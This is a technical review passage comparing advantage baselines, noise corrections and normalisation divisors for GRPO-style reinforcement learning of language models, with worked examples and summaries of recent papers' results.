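Noise-corrected GRPO is designed to be right on average over many groups, so it has to amplify weak signals along with their noise. S-GRPO is designed to keep the error in each group small, so the model learns less from hard prompts. If one of eight responses in a group is accepted and the error rate is 15%, errors alone would explain the acceptance, and S-GRPO gives the group no weight. Noise-corrected GRPO's variance estimate for the same group is negative. With a floor of 0.01 on the variance, the accepted response would get an advantage of 12.5.

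Ignoring such groups throws away useful data if the verifier is more accurate than the trainer assumes. When a model succeeds 5% of the time and the verifier makes no mistakes, 83% of the groups of eight with mixed rewards contain exactly one success. Assuming equal false positive and false negative rates can have the same effect. The second mathematics reward model above had a false positive rate of 2% and a false negative rate of 39%. If it accepts only one response in a group of eight, that response is correct about 87% of the time, but S-GRPO with a symmetric error rate of 20% would discard the group.

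Shen and colleagues tune $q$ rather than measure it. They also count right answers reached by flawed reasoning as noise, and an answer checker can't detect the flawed reasoning. After training on 8,500 MATH problems, S-GRPO averaged 56.0% on four benchmarks with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 53.5% for Dr. GRPO. The gains for two smaller models were 2.4 and 2.2 points. The comparison is uneven because two of the three Dr. GRPO scores came from earlier publications, and each S-GRPO score is the average of a run's three best checkpoints.

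With 20% of the rewards flipped, GRPO failed to improve within 100 steps, while S-GRPO kept learning. GRPO might have improved in a longer run, since random errors mostly slow learning.

### Using a reward model's own uncertainty

A reward model's errors vary from response to response, so a single error rate doesn't describe them. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, June 2026) trains a reward model to predict several quantiles of the score raters would give a response. The paper uses the median as the reward, and uses a held-out set of rated responses to determine how wide an interval must be to contain the true score 90% of the time.

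The method converts each interval's width into a noise variance $n_i$ and subtracts the average, $\bar n$, from the observed variance of the group, $s^2$. With a small constant $\zeta$ for numerical stability, the advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+n_i}\cdot\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_s},\qquad \sigma_s^2=\max(0,\,s^2-\bar n)+\zeta.$$

The first factor is close to 1 for a response with a narrow interval and close to 0 for one with a very wide interval.

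In an example from the paper, the prompt is a request for a brief, practical tip. A concise and useful response scores 8, a long one full of buzzwords scores 20, and the mean of the group of four is 9. Suppose the other two responses score 5.5 and 2.5, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10 for the long response and 1 for each of the others. The observed variance is 44.1 and the average noise variance is $(1+1+1+100)/4=25.75$. Subtracting the noise variance leaves a signal variance of 18.4, or a standard deviation of 4.29.

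| Response | Reward | GRPO advantage | Reliability weight | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise and useful | 8 | −0.15 | 0.95 | −0.22 |
| Second | 5.5 | −0.53 | 0.95 | −0.77 |
| Third | 2.5 | −0.98 | 0.95 | −1.44 |
| Long, full of buzzwords | 20 | 1.66 | 0.16 | 0.40 |

The method cuts the unreliable response's advantage by three quarters. The useful response's advantage is still negative, because the unreliable score raises the group mean and the method doesn't correct for that. Weighting each reward by $1/n_i$ when computing the group mean would lower it to 5.4 and make the useful response's advantage positive.

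The paper's conversion from width to variance also looks wrong. It divides the full width of the interval by 1.645, but for normally distributed errors, 1.645 standard deviations span only half the width. This makes the noise variance four times its correct value. In the example, the average noise variance would be 103, more than the observed variance, so the whole group would drop out of the update.

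If every response in a group is equally uncertain, the formula multiplies GRPO's advantages by $\sigma_s/s$. This factor is again the correlation between observed and true rewards, so S-GRPO and this method apply the same principle to different kinds of score.

Pan and colleagues tested only the reward model and left training a language model with these advantages to future work. On the half of the responses with the narrowest intervals, the reward model's predictions explained 54%, 79% and 99% of the variance in the true scores on three datasets, compared with 53%, 77% and 96% for the best alternatives. The intervals come from data like the reward model's training set, so they may be too narrow for the unusual responses a policy finds while exploiting the reward model, and a wrong score with a narrow interval keeps its full weight.

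### A median baseline

The group mean is a noisy baseline when groups are small. *MC-GRPO* samples one extra response to make the group size odd. It then subtracts the median reward from each reward and divides by the median absolute deviation, the median distance from that baseline. The median response has an advantage of zero, so the trainer drops it and the update still uses $G$ responses.

The goal is to prevent sign flips, in which a response's advantage has the opposite sign from the one it would have with a baseline computed from 128 responses. Flips were most common in groups of two and four. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K for Qwen3-1.7B, including a control that samples the extra response but keeps the mean.

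| Responses in the update | GRPO | GRPO with an extra response | MC-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.9% | 79.7% | 83.5% |
| 4 | 81.3% | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| 8 | 84.5% | 83.3% | 84.6% |

The control rules out extra sampling as the main explanation, though the paper is inconsistent about whether the 83.5% run sampled three or four responses per prompt. The paper also gives results for a combined accuracy and format reward, but the caption for those results describes them as placeholders.

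With right-or-wrong rewards, the median is the result that most of the group got. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), which compares more than 20 advantage formulas, shows that the model then learns only from the less common result, because answers that match the baseline get no advantage. It learns from its successes on prompts that it usually fails, where the baseline is 0, and from its failures on prompts that it usually solves, where the baseline is 1.

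The divisor also fails because more than half of the rewards equal the median, which makes the median absolute deviation zero and leaves the formula dividing by a tiny constant. A trainer with binary rewards should drop the divisor, as the Dr. GRPO version does. That version raised accuracy from 79.2% to 85.4% with two responses in the update, so the gains don't depend on the divisor.

Learning only from successes or only from failures adds noise to the update but does not change its expected direction. Log-probability gradients average to zero, so making successes more likely and making failures less likely move the model the same way on average. If four of nine responses succeed, the squared advantages sum to 4 with a median baseline and 2.2 with a mean baseline, so the noise variance is about 80% higher with the median when all the gradients are of similar size.

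It can also change how varied the model's responses are. Decugis and colleagues trained models with Dr. GRPO while scaling the negative advantages up or down. The entropy of the model's token choices collapsed when successes dominated the update and rose when failures did. Entropy rises in the second case because lowering one token's probability spreads that probability over all the others, and Adam makes this worse by enlarging the tiny gradients of tokens that the model never samples. Decugis and colleagues recommend starting with a balanced update and giving failures extra weight only if entropy collapses. On mostly hard prompts, a median baseline gives all the weight to successes, which is the riskier imbalance.

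A median makes more sense for continuous scores with occasional extreme errors. *MC-GRPO* used only verifier-based mathematics rewards, so it does not show whether the gains carry over to learned reward models.

### Borrowing strength from other prompts

Another way to steady the baseline is to move each group's mean towards the batch mean. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Variance*, base this on a classic result in statistics: when estimating many averages at once, pulling them towards a common value can reduce the total error. For response $i$ to prompt $x$, their baseline is

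$$b_{x,i}=(1-\lambda)\,\bar r_{x,-i}+\lambda\,\bar r_{-x},\qquad \lambda=\frac{B-1}{B}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2/(G-1)}{\tau^2+\sigma^2/(G-1)}.$$

The first mean covers the other responses to the same prompt, and the second covers all the other prompts. As before, $\sigma^2$ is the average within-group variance and $\tau^2$ the variance of success rates across prompts. The trainer estimates both from the other prompts' rewards. The baseline for a response doesn't depend on that response, so the expected gradient stays the same.

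If a batch of 128 prompts has the same variances as the four-prompt batch (0.090 and 0.151), $\lambda$ is 0.37 for groups of two, 0.16 for groups of four and 0.08 for groups of eight. If gradients are about the same size for right and wrong responses, the gradient variance should fall by about 19%, 4% and 1%. The method is therefore most useful for very small groups and for prompts of similar difficulty.

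Zeng and colleagues measured larger reductions, of 11% to 67% in four training runs. Under the same assumption, even a perfect baseline could remove at most half of the variance with two responses per prompt, and less with more responses. They measured the variance in each run on that run's own policy, so part of the difference probably arose because the policies diverged. They also drew many samples from saved checkpoints, and there the new baseline brought gradients closer to the true gradient.

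The paper's most careful comparison used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, trained on GSM8K with five random seeds per setting. Shrinkage scored 55.2%, 57.3% and 58.9% with two, four and eight responses per prompt, while the best of five other baselines scored 54.8%, 56.5% and 58.3%. Shrinkage therefore led by only 0.4 to 0.8 points, and its lead was smallest with two responses, where the theory predicts the most benefit.

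Shrinkage also gives responses in tied groups a small nonzero advantage. If all eight responses to a prompt are right and the batch mean is 0.41, each response gets an advantage of about 0.05. The average gradient is correct only if these contributions are included, so a trainer who uses this baseline shouldn't discard tied groups.

### Limiting extreme scores

Shrinkage does not protect a group from one absurd score. For that, Li and colleagues, who proved the $\sqrt{G-1}$ cap on GRPO's advantages, propose RoVR-GSPO. It builds on GSPO, a variant of GRPO that uses one probability ratio per response instead of one per token. RoVR-GSPO first computes a robust centre $\hat\theta$, which a few extreme rewards can barely move. It then passes each reward's distance from the centre, $u=r_i-\hat\theta$, through

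$$\chi_\kappa(u)=\frac{u}{\sqrt{1+(u/\kappa)^2}}$$

and divides by the root mean square of the results. Small distances hardly change, and none can exceed $\kappa$.

The group from the earlier section, with seven scores from 0.2 to 0.8 and an outlier of 10, shows why the method needs both steps. The table uses the median, 0.55, as a simple robust centre and sets $\kappa$ to 1.

| Method | Scored 0.2 | Scored 0.5 | Scored 0.8 | Scored 10 |
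|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −0.47 | −0.38 | −0.28 | 2.64 |
| Robust centre only | −0.10 | −0.01 | 0.07 | 2.82 |
| Robust centre and limited distances | −0.83 | −0.13 | 0.61 | 2.50 |

A robust centre restores the signs of the advantages, but the extreme score still inflates the divisor, so the other responses remain almost indistinguishable. Limiting the distances from the centre recovers much of the contrast. Li and colleagues found the same on saved reward-model scores. At the largest error they tested, the other responses kept 3.5% of their contrast with a robust centre alone and 52% when the distances were also limited. The extreme response still gets the largest advantage, so the method does more to protect the other responses than to correct the error.

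The method also makes the probability ratios robust, and in training the reward correction contributed less than the rest of the method. Over three runs per setting with a learned reward model, the full method raised the average score on five mathematics benchmarks by 4.0 points. The reward correction alone raised it by 1.0 point, and two thirds of that gain came from AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems.

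The robust centre splits the group into blocks. It is guaranteed to withstand a wholly corrupted block plus a stray error in another block only when the group has at least nine responses, so the guarantee does not cover the common group size of eight. Lowering $\kappa$ limits errors more but also flattens real differences, and on a hard prompt the extreme score may belong to the one good response.

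### Bias after discarding tied groups

Many trainers discard groups with identical rewards. In the groups that remain, the mean is no longer an unbiased estimate of the success rate, as Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, point out. Its expected value is

$$\mathbb E[\bar r\mid\text{mixed group}]=\frac{p-p^G}{1-p^G-(1-p)^G}.$$

For $p=1/8$ and groups of eight, the baseline averages 0.19 over mixed groups instead of 0.125. It is too high on average for any prompt with a success rate below one half, and too low for any prompt above it. If $p$ is below $1/G$, the baseline is too high in every mixed group, because even one success gives a mean of $1/G$.

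This bias mostly disappears from the total update. In Dr. GRPO, a tied group contributes nothing whether or not the trainer discards it. With $p=1/8$, a failure in a mixed group gets an average advantage of −0.18, whereas using the true success rate as the baseline would give −0.125. But 39% of failures occur in groups with no successes, where their advantage is zero. The average over all failures is −0.109, which differs from −0.125 only by the usual factor of 7/8 for groups of eight. Yang and colleagues note that the bias exists only after conditioning on mixed groups.

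Refilling the batch with new, randomly drawn prompts doesn't bring the bias back either, since hard prompts then appear in the batch less often. The bias would return if the trainer kept resampling responses to the same prompt until their rewards differed. The prompt with $p=1/8$ would then get about 1.5 times its proper weight.

Yang and colleagues propose a correction called history-aware adaptive difficulty weighting (HA-DW). It tracks the model's ability $C_t$ across batches by mixing the previous estimate with the current share of correct responses, $b_t$:

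$$C_t=(1-\alpha_t)\,C_{t-1}+\alpha_t\,b_t,$$

where $\alpha_t$ sets how quickly the estimate changes. According to Decugis and colleagues, the method then multiplies the advantages of successes by $\lambda e^{C_t-\bar r}$ and those of failures by $\lambda e^{\bar r-C_t}$, where $\lambda$ is a constant. With $C_t=0.4$ and $\lambda=1$, a success on a prompt solved one time in eight gets 1.32 times its usual advantage and a failure 0.76 times. On a prompt solved seven times in eight, the factors are 0.62 and 1.61.

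Yang and colleagues report better results on five mathematics benchmarks when they add HA-DW to GRPO and its variants. HA-DW increases the weight of both example prompts, by 25% for the hard one and 49% for the easy one, although they describe it as strengthening hard prompts and restraining easy ones. These figures combine the weights on successes and failures, which push in the same expected direction. Since the average update already had little bias, the gains probably come from this new weighting. Like the median, HA-DW favours successes on hard prompts, but less strongly. If a verifier wrongly accepts one response to such a prompt, HA-DW strengthens the error, whereas S-GRPO would suppress it.

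## Choosing what to divide the rewards by

GRPO divides the centred rewards by the group's standard deviation, and Dr. GRPO does not divide at all. *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. *BNPO* (Xiao, Zhang and Cao, 2025) divides by a curve that it refits to the batch at every step. *ReCal* (Yu, Tong et al., 2026) divides by the group's standard deviation and then multiplies by the same standard deviation.

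With right-or-wrong rewards and a group-mean baseline, the divisor determines how much each prompt counts in the update. It doesn't change how the responses to one prompt compare with each other, because it scales all the advantages in a group by the same factor.

### How the divisor weights prompts

Without a divisor, a prompt's average contribution to the update is $\frac{G-1}{G}\nabla p$, where $p$ is the model's success rate on that prompt and $\nabla p$ is the direction that raises it. Dividing the advantages by $d$ divides this contribution by $d$, so training weights a gain in success rate by $1/d$. In a large group, GRPO's divisor is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$.

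| Rule | Weight at p = 1/2 | Weight at p = 1/8 |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by the group's standard deviation | 2 | 3.0 |
| Leave the centred rewards alone | 1 | 1 |
| Multiply by the group's standard deviation | 0.5 | 0.33 |

The ratio within each row matters more than the size of the numbers, since Adam mostly cancels constant factors. Division favours the harder prompt by 1.5 to 1, and multiplication favours the evenly split prompt by the same ratio.

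Bay and Yearick use their identity for a group's gradient to connect GRPO, Dr. GRPO and DAPO. Let $s$ be the group's standard deviation, and let $\bar u_+$ and $\bar u_-$ be the average log-probability gradients of its correct and wrong responses. Under GRPO, each of the $k$ correct responses has an advantage of $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$. Together these add up to $\sqrt{k(G-k)}$, which is $Gs$, and the advantages of the wrong responses add up to $-Gs$. Averaging over the group gives

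$$g_{\text{GRPO}}=s\,(\bar u_+-\bar u_-),\qquad g_{\text{Dr. GRPO}}=s^2\,(\bar u_+-\bar u_-).$$

DAPO uses GRPO's formula but replaces the groups where $s$ is zero. The replacements are drawn at random, so they raise every prompt's average contribution by the same factor and don't change the prompts' relative weights.

#### Difficulty bias

The paper that introduced Dr. GRPO objects that the division gives too much weight to very easy and very hard prompts, which it calls a question-level difficulty bias. In a large group, a prompt that the model solves 5% or 95% of the time gets a weight of 4.6, compared with 2 for a prompt it solves half the time. Bay and Yearick, building on earlier work, describe the division as changing the objective. If $p$ is the model's success rate on a prompt, Dr. GRPO raises the average of $p$, while GRPO raises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$, whose slope, $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$,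 is the weight given above. Going from 0% to 10% on one prompt therefore raises GRPO's objective 3.2 times as much as going from 45% to 55% on another.

Both objectives reach their maximum when the model solves every prompt. The weights matter when training stops before then, or when learning one prompt interferes with learning another. Someone who wants the highest average accuracy on the training prompts has a reason to prefer equal weights. The bias may suit someone who mainly wants progress on hard prompts, although it also favours prompts that the model has nearly mastered.

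Bay and Yearick calculate the size of this bias using the solve rates in Big-Math. For very large groups, prompts solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time contribute 13.9% of the gradient without the division and 24.7% with it. In their simulation with eight responses per prompt, the share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%.

Small groups weaken the bias because their responses often all get the same reward. A prompt with a 5% success rate has no correct response in 66% of groups of eight, and those groups contribute nothing under either rule. Averaged over all groups of eight, GRPO's weight is 2.5 for this prompt and 1.9 for one with a 50% success rate, a ratio of 1.3 compared with 2.3 in large groups. Bay and Yearick find that reaching 95% of the large-group gradient takes 11 responses at a 50% success rate but 69 at 5%.

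Their simulation trained 6,000 artificial prompts, each with its own single parameter, for 150 steps. The hardest quarter of the prompts reached an average success rate of 99% with GRPO and 88% with Dr. GRPO. DAPO was faster than both but sampled 3.5 times as many groups. Dr. GRPO's coefficient $s^2$ is at most half of GRPO's $s$, so some of its lag may come from smaller steps rather than the weighting. The simulation also leaves out interference between prompts, since no two share a parameter.

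### The four-prompt batch under each rule

Hu and colleagues propose two versions of REINFORCE++. The plain version subtracts the batch mean and divides by the batch standard deviation, so it works even with one response per prompt. The version with a group baseline first subtracts each group's mean, then divides by the standard deviation of the centred rewards.

The standard deviation of the raw rewards is a larger divisor than that of the centred rewards because it also includes the variance between prompts. In the example batch, where the model solved the four prompts 8, 4, 1 and 0 times out of eight, the two values are 0.49 and 0.30. The table shows the advantages for the two mixed groups.

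| Rule | 4 of 8: right | 4 of 8: wrong | 1 of 8: right | 1 of 8: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group standard deviation (GRPO) | 1.00 | −1.00 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| No division (Dr. GRPO) | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.88 | −0.13 |
| Group mean, batch deviation of raw rewards | 1.02 | −1.02 | 1.78 | −0.25 |
| Group mean, batch deviation of centred rewards | 1.67 | −1.67 | 2.92 | −0.42 |
| Fitted curve (BNPO) | 0.47 | −0.47 | 0.87 | −0.12 |
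| Centred reward times group deviation | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.29 | −0.04 |
| Batch mean and batch deviation (plain REINFORCE++) | 1.21 | −0.83 | 1.21 | −0.83 |

All the responses in the two tied groups have an advantage of zero under every rule except the last, plain REINFORCE++. It gives them +1.21 or −0.83 because it subtracts the batch mean, not because of its divisor.

Within one batch, the two rows with a group mean and a batch-wide deviation give advantages in the same proportions as Dr. GRPO, because a shared divisor changes only the size of the whole update. The two versions change that size differently during training. Suppose that in a batch of 128 prompts, 120 are tied, half of them solved and half unsolved, and the other eight are evenly split. The raw deviation is 0.5, so each response in a mixed group has an advantage of 1 or −1. The centred deviation is 0.125, which makes the advantages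 4 and −4. The centred deviation also depends on filtering. In the example batch, it rises from 0.30 to 0.42 if the trainer discards the tied groups first.

#### BNPO's fitted curve

Xiao and colleagues treat the success rates of the prompts in a batch as draws from a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. They choose its parameters $a$ and $b$ to match the mean and variance of the measured success rates. The divisor for a prompt with success rate $p$ is then another Beta density,

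$$d(p)=\frac{p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}}{B(\alpha,\beta)},\qquad \alpha=1+\frac a3,\quad \beta=1+\frac b3,$$

where $B(\alpha,\beta)$ makes the area under the curve equal to 1. Setting $\alpha=\beta=1$ gives no division, and $\alpha=\beta=3/2$ gives GRPO's division apart from a constant.

In the example batch, the success rates have a mean of 0.406 and a variance of 0.151. This gives $\alpha=1.08$ and $\beta=1.12$, so BNPO hardly differs from Dr. GRPO. As the prompts become more alike in difficulty, BNPO's weighting moves towards GRPO's and can go beyond it. With a mean success rate of 0.5 and a variance of 0.02, a prompt solved one time in eight would have nearly five times the weight of one solved half the time, though such a prompt would be rare in that batch.

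Xiao and colleagues prove that their choice of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ minimises gradient variance among all divisors of this form, assuming that the length of a response's log-probability gradient is unrelated to its advantage. However, lower variance is only an improvement if the signal doesn't shrink with it. Their measurements don't account for this either. After 100 steps, the gradient variance was 2,652 with GRPO, 354 without division and 235 with BNPO. GRPO's divisor is never above 0.5, so dividing by it at least doubles every advantage and at least quadruples the variance, without making the gradient's direction any less reliable.

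#### ReCal's cancelling factors

ReCal trains a model to decide which of several other language models to consult on a question. Its reward has five components, including the quality of the answer, the format and the number of calls. Yu and colleagues divide each component by its own standard deviation within the group and add the results. They then divide the standard deviation of the group's total reward by the batch average, keep this ratio within fixed limits, and multiply the sum by it. Finally, they normalise the advantages separately for each dataset.

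With a single reward, the multiplication cancels the division unless one of the limits applies, so the weights are equal instead of the 0.5 and 0.33 in the first table. If all four example prompts came from the same dataset, the final advantages would be the same as those of REINFORCE++ with a group baseline. ReCal differs from these simpler methods only when there are several reward components or datasets.

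It averaged 0.481 over seven question-answering datasets, compared with 0.456 when Yu and colleagues removed both the multiplication and the per-dataset normalisation. Because they removed the two steps together, the result does not show whether the multiplication helped.

### Division as a step size

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) makes the best theoretical case for GRPO's divisor, which it interprets as a step size that adapts to each prompt. On a sharply curved surface, the gradient is accurate only over a short distance, so the longest safe step is inversely proportional to the curvature. A single step size for all prompts has to be small enough for the prompt with the sharpest curvature.

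Reward variance limits this curvature. For a simplified model that scores responses using fixed features, Ge and colleagues prove that

$$\|\nabla^2 p\|\le 4X^2\,p(1-p),$$

where $X$ is the largest norm of the prompts' feature matrices. A nearly decided prompt therefore has low curvature and can take a longer step, and dividing by the standard deviation provides one.

The formula contains the variance, while GRPO divides by the standard deviation, its square root. Ge and colleagues get the square root by showing that the curvature is at most $\tfrac52X^2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ in a small region around the current parameters. But they also prove that the gradient's length is at most $2X\,p(1-p)$ and that the variance cannot change much over a short distance, so dividing by the variance would also be safe. The argument supports longer steps on nearly decided prompts, but not the standard deviation in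 particular.

For training without division, Ge and colleagues bound the smallest squared gradient reached in $T$ steps by a constant divided by $T$. With division, the bound is $C$ times as large, where $C$ is 2.5 times the average group standard deviation over all prompts and steps. Division therefore gives a smaller bound if that average is below 0.4, which is easy to satisfy because a group's standard deviation is at most 0.5 and is near zero for many prompts. In their experiments, $C$ ended between 0.28 and 0.47. It was also below 1 early in the smaller runs, when all the methods performed similarly, so a low $C$ does not ensure a visible gain.

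The theorem assumes that gradients are exact, that each prompt has one correct answer, and that learning one prompt never affects another. The first assumption matters most here, because in real training the prompts with the longest steps also have the noisiest groups, and a small deviation may come from a scoring error. Ge and colleagues did find some support in a real model for the link between variance and curvature. An approximate measure of curvature had a correlation of 0.41 with reward variance at the same checkpoint, and almost none with variance from a different checkpoint.

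#### Three phases of training

Ge and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on GSM8K for 500 steps, with eight responses per prompt, and distinguish three phases:

- **Steps 0 to 100:** GRPO's division made no difference. Many groups were tied, and the prompts with mixed groups had similar success rates, so their divisors were similar too.
- **Steps 100 to 300:** Success rates spread out and GRPO pulled ahead of training without division, by about 3 points on the easier problems and 7 on the harder ones.
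- **Steps 300 to 500:** The gap stopped growing and narrowed to between 2 and 3 points. The gradients of different prompts had begun to overlap more, which weakens the theory's assumption of independent prompts. On the easier problems, accuracy was also close to its ceiling.

The sequence fits the theory, since a per-prompt divisor can help only when the prompts differ. But the ceiling would also narrow any early lead in learning speed, whatever caused it.

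### What the comparisons found

The experiments by Ge and colleagues are the most direct comparison, because every method used the same group-mean baseline and optimizer. Their batch-wide divisor is the standard deviation of the raw rewards. The table shows final accuracy, averaged over three runs.

| Model and problems | Group deviation | Batch deviation | No division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K easy | 97.2% | 96.1% | 95.1% |
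| 1.5B, GSM8K hard | 87.1% | 85.3% | 84.2% |
| 1.5B, MATH level 2 | 58.3% | 55.7% | 54.1% |
| 7B, MATH training problems | 85.9% | 85.4% | 86.1% |

For the smaller model, dividing by the group's deviation was best in every row. All the methods used the learning rate that was best without division, which if anything should have favoured not dividing. Ge and colleagues report similar results when each method used its own best learning rate.

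Part of the gain probably doesn't come from how prompts are weighted. Dividing by the batch deviation scored 1.0 to 1.6 points higher than not dividing, although both give prompts the same relative weights. That difference must come from the size of the updates or from chance. Comparing group and batch deviation isolates the effect of weighting better, and the gain in that comparison was 1.1 to 2.6 points.

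For the 7B model, all three methods scored within one point of each other. The model solved 68% of the training problems before training began, so few groups were mixed and their success rates were similar. In a single run on harder problems, with a separate test on the AMC competition, dividing by the group deviation scored about 2 points higher than dividing by the batch deviation and 6 points higher than not dividing.

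Ge and colleagues also tested a method that draws prompts in proportion to the estimated standard deviation of their rewards and then divides by the group's standard deviation. It had the best score on the 7B model's training problems, 87.1%. A prompt's total weight depends on how often the trainer draws it and how much the divisor enlarges its update. Here the two factors cancel, so the average update has the same direction as in Dr. GRPO. The method does better because it uses fewer samples on prompts that the model has already solved.

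#### Results that favour other divisors

Xiao and colleagues found almost no difference between dividing the rewards and not dividing them. They trained two models on 7,500 MATH problems with 16 responses per problem and averaged each model's scores on four benchmarks. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 38.4% with GRPO, 38.9% without division and 39.5% with BNPO. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 47.1%, 47.1% and 48.0%, respectively. The results table doesn't show how much scores varied between training runs, and differences below a point could easily be chance.

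Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested base versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, using 128 prompts per batch and eight responses each. They first removed the standard deviation from a batch-wide normalisation. This made training more stable and more accurate on easy problems but made little difference on hard ones. As a model masters easy problems, the batch deviation shrinks, so dividing by it makes the updates larger when the model has less left to learn. At 95% correct the deviation is 0.22, and dividing by it multiplies the centred rewards by 4.6, compared with 2 when half the responses are correct.

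Liu and colleagues then compared dividing by the batch deviation with dividing by the group deviation, using the group-mean baseline for both. The batch deviation did better for both models, the opposite of what Ge and colleagues found for their smaller model. Liu and colleagues report learning curves instead of final scores, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge. The two studies also used different models and training problems. With eight right-or-wrong responses per group, the methods differ only by a moderate reweighting of prompts, so it is not surprising that the better choice varies.

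Hu and colleagues argue that GRPO's division is biased because a response's own reward affects the divisor. In their proof, the division is unbiased only if the average advantage equals the reward's true distance from its mean. Dividing by the exact standard deviation would also fail this test unless that deviation equals 1. With right-or-wrong rewards, the division doesn't change the average direction of each prompt's gradient, so it biases only the prompts' relative weights. With graded rewards, it can also change the direction.

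In experiments that trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems with Python, REINFORCE++ with a group baseline averaged 24.1% on five benchmarks, and GRPO averaged 22.6%. About 70% of the 1.5-point difference came from the small AIME 2025 test, and the two methods also used different drift penalties. On logic puzzles, plain REINFORCE++ scored 62.1 and GRPO scored 55.7, but those two methods differ in their baseline as well as their divisor.

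Hu and colleagues also cite three later projects as third-party support, though their lead author, Jian Hu, co-authored one of them, *Part I*. They report that the second, ScaleRL, found batch-wide normalisation slightly better in both efficiency and final performance. The third, DLER, cut off long responses during training and found that accuracy declined with group-wise normalisation, while batch-wide normalisation stayed stable.

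#### A retrieval task where batch normalisation failed

*Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to add helpful words to search queries and documents. The reward was a search-ranking score between 0 and 1, averaged over random combinations of rewritten documents. Because of this random sampling, the rewards of equally good responses still had a variance of about 0.00001. GRPO's division by the standard deviation turned these differences into advantages as large as those from real differences in quality.

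Plain REINFORCE++ avoided that problem but hardly learned. Some queries are much harder than others, so subtracting the batch mean often gave the responses to one query all positive or all negative advantages. On a medical collection, the model trained this way scored at most 0.366 with keyword search and 0.354 with a neural search method, compared with 0.363 and 0.371 before training. Subtracting the group mean without dividing raised the scores to 0.403 and 0.384.

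The study is stronger evidence against dividing graded rewards by a group's own standard deviation than against using a batch-wide divisor. It shows that a batch mean is a poor baseline when prompts differ in difficulty, but it did not test a batch-wide divisor with a group mean, which would have removed the differences between queries.

### Choosing a divisor

For right-or-wrong rewards, the choice of divisor matters more as groups get larger. The largest possible ratio between the divisors of two mixed groups is 1.5 with eight responses, 2.1 with 16 and 4.0 with 64. With eight responses, either GRPO or Dr. GRPO is a reasonable choice, though the results of Ge and colleagues slightly favour GRPO when prompts vary in difficulty and the verifier is accurate. With large groups, the trainer should decide deliberately whether to give rare successes extra weight, as GRPO does.

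False positives are a reason to leave out the division, because dividing, as GRPO does, gives more relative weight to hard prompts, where accepted responses are most likely to be wrong. A trainer who has no estimate of the error rates also has reason to leave it out.

The case against dividing by the group's standard deviation is stronger when a judge or reward model gives graded rewards, because the division magnifies scoring noise in nearly tied groups. A safer default is to subtract the group mean and either skip the division or divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. If the batch mixes tasks whose rewards have different scales, using a separate standard deviation for each task keeps one task from dominating. The divisor still needs a minimum well above the scorer's noise, in case almost every group in a task is tied.

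Changing the divisor also changes the weight of the reward relative to other parts of the objective. In the mixed groups of the example batch, the typical size of an advantage falls from 1 under GRPO to 0.42 under Dr. GRPO. A drift penalty with the same $\beta$ is then about 2.4 times as strong relative to the reward, and a cap on gradient length applies less often. A fair comparison requires adjusting $\beta$ and tuning the learning rate for each rule.

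Training libraries usually offer the choice as a single setting. In late-2025 versions of Hugging Face's TRL, `scale_rewards` accepts `group`, `batch` or `none`, and `batch` uses the deviation of the raw rewards. In verl, which Ge and colleagues used, `norm_adv_by_std_in_grpo` turns the group division on or off, and REINFORCE++ is a separate advantage estimator. Names and defaults change between versions, but running the four-prompt batch through the code will show which divisor it uses. The only success in the third group should have an advantage of about 2.65 with the group deviation, 0.88 with no division, 1.78 with the raw batch deviation or 2.92 with the centred batch deviation. Software that uses $n-1$ in the deviation will give slightly lower values in the three cases with division.

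## Scaling the whole update by how reliable the batch is

Divisors and baselines change the relative weights of the responses in a batch. A trainer can also leave those weights unchanged and scale the whole update, taking a larger step when the batch is reliable and a smaller one when it isn't. This requires measuring reliability before the update, which is difficult.

### How one batch can move the policy too far

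GRPO often takes a single gradient step per batch, so random noise in the rewards directly affects that step. *Slow-Fast Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that normalising rewards within groups only partly reduces this effect, because the result still depends on fluctuations within each batch.

A batch can be an outlier even when its mean reward is ordinary. A batch of very hard prompts has a low mean reward, but its gradient is often small because most of its groups are tied. Unusually large gradients have other causes, such as one extreme reward-model score under Dr. GRPO, or a batch-wide divisor that is tiny because nearly every group is tied.

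Even a gradient that points the right way can do harm if the step is too long. Suk and Duan (2026), in *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*, study one prompt with success rate $p$. If a small step has length $\eta$, they prove that

$$\Big|\,\text{change in }\log\frac{p}{1-p}\;-\;\eta\Delta\,\Big|\;\le\;C\eta^2,$$

where $\Delta$ is the slope of the log-odds in the direction of the step and $C$ depends on how sharply the model's probabilities respond to its parameters. The success rate is therefore certain to rise if $\eta$ is below $\Delta/C$. Suk and Duan also construct a case in which every step points uphill but is far too long, and the success rate falls at each step until it reaches zero. Noise lowers the safe length, because $\Delta$ is proportional to the cosine between the step and the best direction.

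The batch also affects later updates, through the optimizer. Adam keeps a running average $\bar g$ of each parameter's gradient and another, $\bar q$, of its square, and moves the parameter by $\eta\,\bar g/\sqrt{\bar q}$. At the usual settings, a new gradient enters $\bar g$ with a weight of 0.1, and its square enters $\bar q$ with a weight of 0.001. Suppose a parameter's gradients typically have size 1, and one batch produces a much larger one. The table shows how far that batch moves the parameter, in multiples of the learning rate.

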